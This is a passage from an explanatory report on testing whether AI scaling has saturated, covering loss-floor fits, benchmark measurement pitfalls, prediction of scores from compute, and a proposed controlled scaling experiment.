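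| Ability gained per unit of loss | Loss falls, but models with the same further training gain no abilities | Lower loss still brings higher scores | Lower loss goes with higher scores among open-weight models, but OpenAI's fast fall in loss in 2026 brought no matching acceleration in scores | Reinforcement learning improved over the same period, and index points are not a natural unit |
| Height at which reinforcement learning curves flatten | The same height, whatever the compute or the base model | Higher with a larger base model or more compute | ScaleRL's ceiling rose with a larger model, in runs far below the frontier | Rounding errors or faulty test problems can create a ceiling |
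| Joint training on several kinds of input, against separate training | Separate models do better at every size | The joint model overtakes them at some size | Speech and text crossed over at about 30 billion parameters, but other combinations still interfere | An average can hide failures on questions that need both inputs |
| Penalty for combining domains | Stays as large when models grow | Shrinks by more than better knowledge of each domain explains | Unclear, because XDomainBench shows no consistent improvement with size but scores answers unreliably | Gaps in single domains multiply when a question needs several |
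| Lead of a new architecture | Grows with compute while the old design levels off | Stays constant or shrinks | The lead of mixture-of-experts over dense transformers grew in experiments up to about 10²² operations | An old design can fall behind while still improving, as the LSTM did |

### Two curves that part too late

The re-fits of DeepMind's results gave very different floors for the same runs. A simpler curve, loss = E + k × C^(−a), where C is compute and E is the floor, shows how that can happen. Suppose a company has trained models over three orders of magnitude of compute, and measures C in multiples of its smallest run. Here are two invented curves it might fit:

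high floor: loss = 1.70 + 1.00 × C^(−0.150)

low floor: loss = 1.50 + 1.19 × C^(−0.113)

| Compute | High floor | Low floor | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.700 | 2.690 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 2.408 | 2.417 | −0.009 |
| 100 | 2.201 | 2.207 | −0.006 |
| 1,000 (largest run so far) | 2.055 | 2.045 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 1.951 | 1.920 | 0.031 |
| 100,000 | 1.878 | 1.824 | 0.054 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.826 | 1.750 | 0.076 |
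| 1,000,000,000 | 1.745 | 1.614 | 0.130 |

If chance and imperfect tuning typically shift a measured loss by 0.01, the company can't use the first four rows to tell the curves apart. Yet the largest model still has 0.545 of reducible loss on the low-floor curve, about 50% more than the 0.355 on the high-floor curve.

The compute needed to decide between the low floor and the high floor depends on whether both sides fix their curves in advance. If they do, one run with ten times the compute of the largest so far is probably enough, because the predictions at that scale differ by three times the noise. If the low-floor side can adjust k and a after seeing the result, its curve can stay within 0.017 of the high-floor curve over all four orders of magnitude. Forcing a mismatch of more than 0.03 somewhere would then take a run about a thousand times larger than the largest so far. For a series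 that ends at 10²⁵ operations, the next run would need 10²⁶ operations in the first case and 10²⁸ in the second.

The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 are a real example. The forum post *a quick note on ai scaling asymptotes* plots OpenAI's law, which has no floor, against DeepMind's, which has one at 1.69. The curves are similar over a certain range and then part. OpenAI's falls below DeepMind's floor at about 7 × 10²³ operations, little more than twice GPT-3's compute. (The comparison is rough, because the two teams trained on different text.)

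Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) saw the same thing with small transformers in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They fitted the law to several separate samples of runs with 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed near the data but gave widely different floors. They concluded that estimates of the floor are unreliable until the curve begins to saturate.

The floor also affects the fitted slope. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a curve to six models from the Pythia family, all trained on the same text, and found that leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two. So two people can fit the same losses and disagree about how fast a model family is improving.

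A partial remedy is to subtract one run's loss from another's, which cancels the floor, E. *Skaling* does this for pairs in which one run used at least as much of both resources as the other and reached a lower loss. It fits the other constants to these differences and then recovers E. This method removes most of the standard formula's errors in predicting larger runs.

A better check is to leave some of the larger runs out of the fit and then predict them. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends this, along with repeating runs from different random starting points, before anyone uses a fit to plan a bigger budget. If the prediction errors drift steadily in one direction, the slope or the floor is changing.

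The curve that best fits existing results may not best predict later ones. Rovai (2026), in *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery*, studied simple programs that accumulate algebraic rules, not language models. A curve that levels off fitted all five runs better than a plain power law over 500 rounds. But when Rovai fitted both to the first 100 rounds and predicted the rest, the power law won every time, because the levelling-off curve had put the bend too early. For Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics, however, the levelling-off curve predicted the number of new files about seven times more accurately than the power law. Fitting a formula that includes a ceiling will produce an estimate of one whether or not it is near, so a good fit is weak evidence of saturation.

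### Models that don't belong on one curve

Even when loss is plotted against compute, a poor balance between parameters and training text can look like saturation, as with MT-NLG, which had too many parameters for its text. Frontier models now have the opposite imbalance, with up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters by Patel and Han's estimate. By the 2024 re-fit of DeepMind's formula, a model a tenth of Chinchilla's size, trained on ten times as much text, would use the same compute but have a loss 0.057 higher. A well-balanced model could reach roughly the same loss with a sixth of the compute. If a company switched to small, long-trained models just as it increased its budget, its loss could therefore stay level even though scaling worked as before.

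Unbalanced models can also help locate the floor. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) notes that at very large budgets the irreducible loss dominates, so every reasonable split between parameters and text gives almost the same result. With a million times Chinchilla's compute, the penalty for the split above shrinks from 0.057 to about 0.006. A developer could train one deliberately unbalanced model at its largest budget and compare it with the balanced one. If the unbalanced model did much worse, the loss would still be some distance above the floor, and the developer wouldn't need to estimate E to know this. A small penalty would be harder to interpret, because the best split might have moved.

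Dates are a worse axis than compute, so the slopes that Cotra and Denain measured don't test whether scaling has saturated.

### Comparing ability, domains and designs

Ability per unit of loss is hard to measure because a capabilities index has no natural unit. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares such an index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. It also describes a contestant whose chance of beating someone on a mathematics test rises from 50 to 73 to 88 per cent. A common statistical scale puts these chances at 0, 1 and 2, but that doesn't make the two steps equal gains in mathematical ability. A bend in a chart of index score against loss could therefore come from how the index spaces the models. The order of the models is more reliable. If a base model with lower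 loss gets the same further training as its predecessor and still doesn't beat it on varied new tasks, scaling has stopped improving ability.

The comparison also requires models trained on the same text. Lourie and colleagues found that small models with equal loss had similar accuracy on several easy benchmarks, whichever of two transformer designs they used. They warn that this no longer holds when the training data change. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) likewise found that the training data, rather than the architecture, determine how a model's loss on one text relates to its loss on another. A developer who trains on more textbooks and fewer forum posts may get a model with different abilities at the same loss.

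For reinforcement learning, a company could run one training recipe at several compute levels on base models of several sizes. If the curves all flattened at the same score, the cause might be the recipe or the test problems, and better pretraining would not help until someone fixed it. If they flattened at higher scores for larger base models, pretraining would still be raising the ceiling. ScaleRL's estimated ceiling rose with the size of the base model, but a ceiling extrapolated from an early part of a run is as uncertain as a loss floor.

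Before comparing models on the penalty for combining domains, researchers need to correct for gaps in single fields. If those gaps are independent, a weak model that answers 60 per cent of questions in each of two fields could score at most 36 per cent on questions that need both, and a strong model that answers 90 per cent could score at most 81 per cent. If they actually score 27 and 77 per cent, the weak model achieves 75 per cent of what its knowledge allows and the strong one 95 per cent. If the binding argument is right, this ratio will stay low as models grow. A comparison of joint and separate training should also give the separate models as much compute in total as the joint model. Otherwise, the joint model may win just because it trained for longer.

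Architectures are harder to compare fairly, because which one comes out ahead can depend on the floor. Lourie and colleagues compared transformers that rescale their internal numbers before each main operation ("pre-norm") with ones that rescale them afterwards ("post-norm"). Pre-norm did better at the sizes they trained. When they gave each design its own floor, post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm beyond those sizes, but pre-norm stayed ahead when both shared a floor.

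*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) argues for fitting different models with the same loss floor. It compares models for text and images with and without a separate vision network. Both kinds predict the same data with the same objective, so in theory the unpredictable part is the same for both, and separate floors may merely absorb other differences. The paper also tests how much its results depend on the floor. Lowering the floor almost to zero reduces every exponent, but with a vision network the exponent on mixed input (0.144) remains about twice the exponent on text (0.073). That makes this result more trustworthy than one that depends on the choice of floor.

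But giving both designs the same floor assumes that neither has a limit of its own above it. This is reasonable when choosing between two similar transformers, but it assumes the answer when the dispute is about whether one architecture saturates.

Small tests can also miss an architecture's advantage if it grows with scale. In a hypothetical example from Davidson, a mixture-of-experts model uses 10% less compute than a dense model at 10²⁰ operations and 75% less at 10²⁵.

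### Why benchmarks mislead in both directions

Faulty questions cap a benchmark's score and also make improvements below that cap look smaller. If a test marks correct answers as wrong on a tenth of its questions, a model that halves its errors on the rest, from 12 to 6 per cent, will lower its reported error rate only from about 21 to 15 per cent.

Leaked answers inflate scores and hide part of any later improvement. If a fifth of the questions appear with their answers in the training text, a model that can solve half of the others will score 60 per cent. A better model that can solve 70 per cent of the others will score 76, so a gain of 20 points looks like 16. If testers then write new questions, the better model's score drops to 70, and readers may think it has got worse.

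All-or-nothing scoring can turn smooth gains into jumps, and it also hides the gains that come before a jump. Take a task of 50 steps, in which a single mistake ruins the result, and suppose each enlargement of the model halves the mistakes per step:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of finishing the task |
| --- | --- |
| 80 per cent | 0.001 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 8 per cent |
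| 97.5 per cent | 28 per cent |
| 98.75 per cent | 53 per cent |

After the first enlargement, testers with a hundred attempts would probably still see no successes and might conclude that size doesn't help. Two enlargements later, they might report a sudden new ability. The jump in the finishing rate still matters to anyone who needs the task done, even if researchers can learn little from it about how the model is changing.

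### Predicting scores from compute

Partial credit doesn't always remove such jumps. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, following each question through the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score.

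The model assigns a probability to every answer it could write, including the right one. The scoring program keeps only the listed options' probabilities, rescales them to add up to 1, and marks the most probable option right or wrong. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, the log-probability of the right answer correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75) for about 90 per cent of questions. That share fell to 40 per cent after the program discarded everything but the listed options. Marking each question right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

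Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on how the probability of each wrong answer changes, as well as that of the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2 per cent and each of three wrong answers 1 per cent. The right answer has 40 per cent of the probability among the options, and the model is marked correct. A larger model gives the right answer 6 per cent, one tempting wrong answer 8 per cent and the other two 0.5 per cent each. The right answer is now three times as probable and still has a 40 per cent share, but the model is marked wrong because one wrong answer is more probable. Switching to a graded measure, the Brier score, hardly helped, since it also depends on the wrong options.

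Individual questions can be erratic while a benchmark's average is fairly smooth. In December 2025, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, showed that they could predict averages directly from training compute, without going through loss. The team, at Apple, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens, and tested twelve benchmarks. With the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed at 20, this formula fitted well:

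−log(score) = A / C^α

The score lies between 0 and 1, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first remove the effect of guessing, so that with four options 25 per cent counts as 0 and 62.5 per cent as a half. To see what the formula implies, suppose each tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side, starting from 4:

| Compute | −log(score) | Score | Gain in points |
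| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 1.8 per cent | |
| 10 | 2 | 13.5 per cent | 11.7 |
| 100 | 1 | 36.8 per cent | 23.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 60.7 per cent | 23.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 77.9 per cent | 17.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.125 | 88.2 per cent | 10.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.063 | 93.9 per cent | 5.7 |

One unchanging law produces slow early progress, a rapid rise and what looks like a plateau.

Krajewski and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to runs with at most 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicting scores for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from half a point on the science questions of SciQ to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A more flexible formula, which lets the trend change slope partway, was more accurate on half of the benchmarks but slightly worse on average, with an error of 2.5 points. If the scores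 had begun to saturate within that range, the flexible formula should have been clearly more accurate. Predicting loss from compute and then score from loss was also less accurate, because the errors of the two steps compound.

This is good evidence that average scores are more predictable than critics had supposed, but three features limit its use in the dispute. The basic formula assumes that unlimited compute would bring a perfect score, so it can't predict a lower ceiling, though an appendix adds one to allow for faulty questions. The predictions also reach less than one order of magnitude beyond the data. For each benchmark, the team fitted only runs that scored at least five points above guessing, since lower scores were too noisy. So the method can extend a trend once a model has begun to succeed, but it can't predict when an ability will first appear, which is what Rushing and Gomez-Lavin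 wanted from defenders of scaling. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39 per cent of tasks scaled reliably, so success on twelve popular benchmarks may not carry over to others.

### A test that varies only scale

Most of these signs would be easier to read in a single experiment that fixed the architecture and the data and changed only the scale. Larger models need more text, so "fixed data" means that every model draws fresh tokens at random from the same large pool. The experiment could run like this:

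1. Choose one architecture, one tokenizer and one pool of text, and set aside a test sample that is newer than anything in the pool.
2. Train models at budgets of 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations, with several sizes at each budget, and repeat the smaller runs.
3. Ask both sides to publish their predictions for 10²⁵ operations, including the loss and the scores on new tasks.
4. Train the largest model, and give all the models the same reinforcement learning.
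5. If the largest model falls short, train a different architecture on the same text with the same budgets.

At twenty tokens per parameter, the largest model would have about 290 billion parameters and need 5.8 trillion tokens. The last step matters because the original architecture would appear to be the limit only if a rival architecture kept improving on the same text.

Small models need careful tuning. Lourie and colleagues found no visible scaling law when they tried 4 training configurations (learning rates and similar settings) at each size, and an accurate one only with 256. Larger models were less sensitive to tuning. The share of configurations that came close to the best result rose from 8 per cent at 4 million parameters to 28 per cent at 134 million. Poor tuning therefore hurts small models most, which makes the curve look steeper than it is and later makes well-tuned large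 models seem disappointing. Small models also take little compute to tune. One run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million.

Some public model families come close to this design, but they use too little compute. Krajewski and colleagues used one architecture throughout and released their losses and scores. The seven Cerebras-GPT models, which range from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, also share an architecture and a training dataset. Pythia's eight models vary in size but were all trained on 300 billion tokens, so their data doesn't grow with model size. Training the largest models in these families took roughly 2 × 10²² to 4 × 10²² operations, thousands of times less than 10²⁶. As the two invented curves show, results from so much less compute can leave the floor almost unknown.

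Published studies are also hard to combine. Li's *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws* surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling and found that 45 fitted a power law, but most left out details needed to reproduce the fit.

The largest models are mostly closed. The AI company Magic explains in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that it had to compare its own work with open-weight models because the base models behind Claude, Gemini and GPT are not openly available. Even with open models, it found that some software for running them gave faulty probabilities. It also extracted its test documents with a different program from the one it used for training, because a model can learn a program's quirks and seem better at predicting text than it is.

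Kaplan notes that companies rarely share their own measurements. Even full disclosure of past models would not be a controlled test, because companies change the text, the architecture and the training method between generations. For a controlled test, a company would have to keep the same recipe while scaling up, and use 10²⁵ operations to train a model that its own newer methods could beat.
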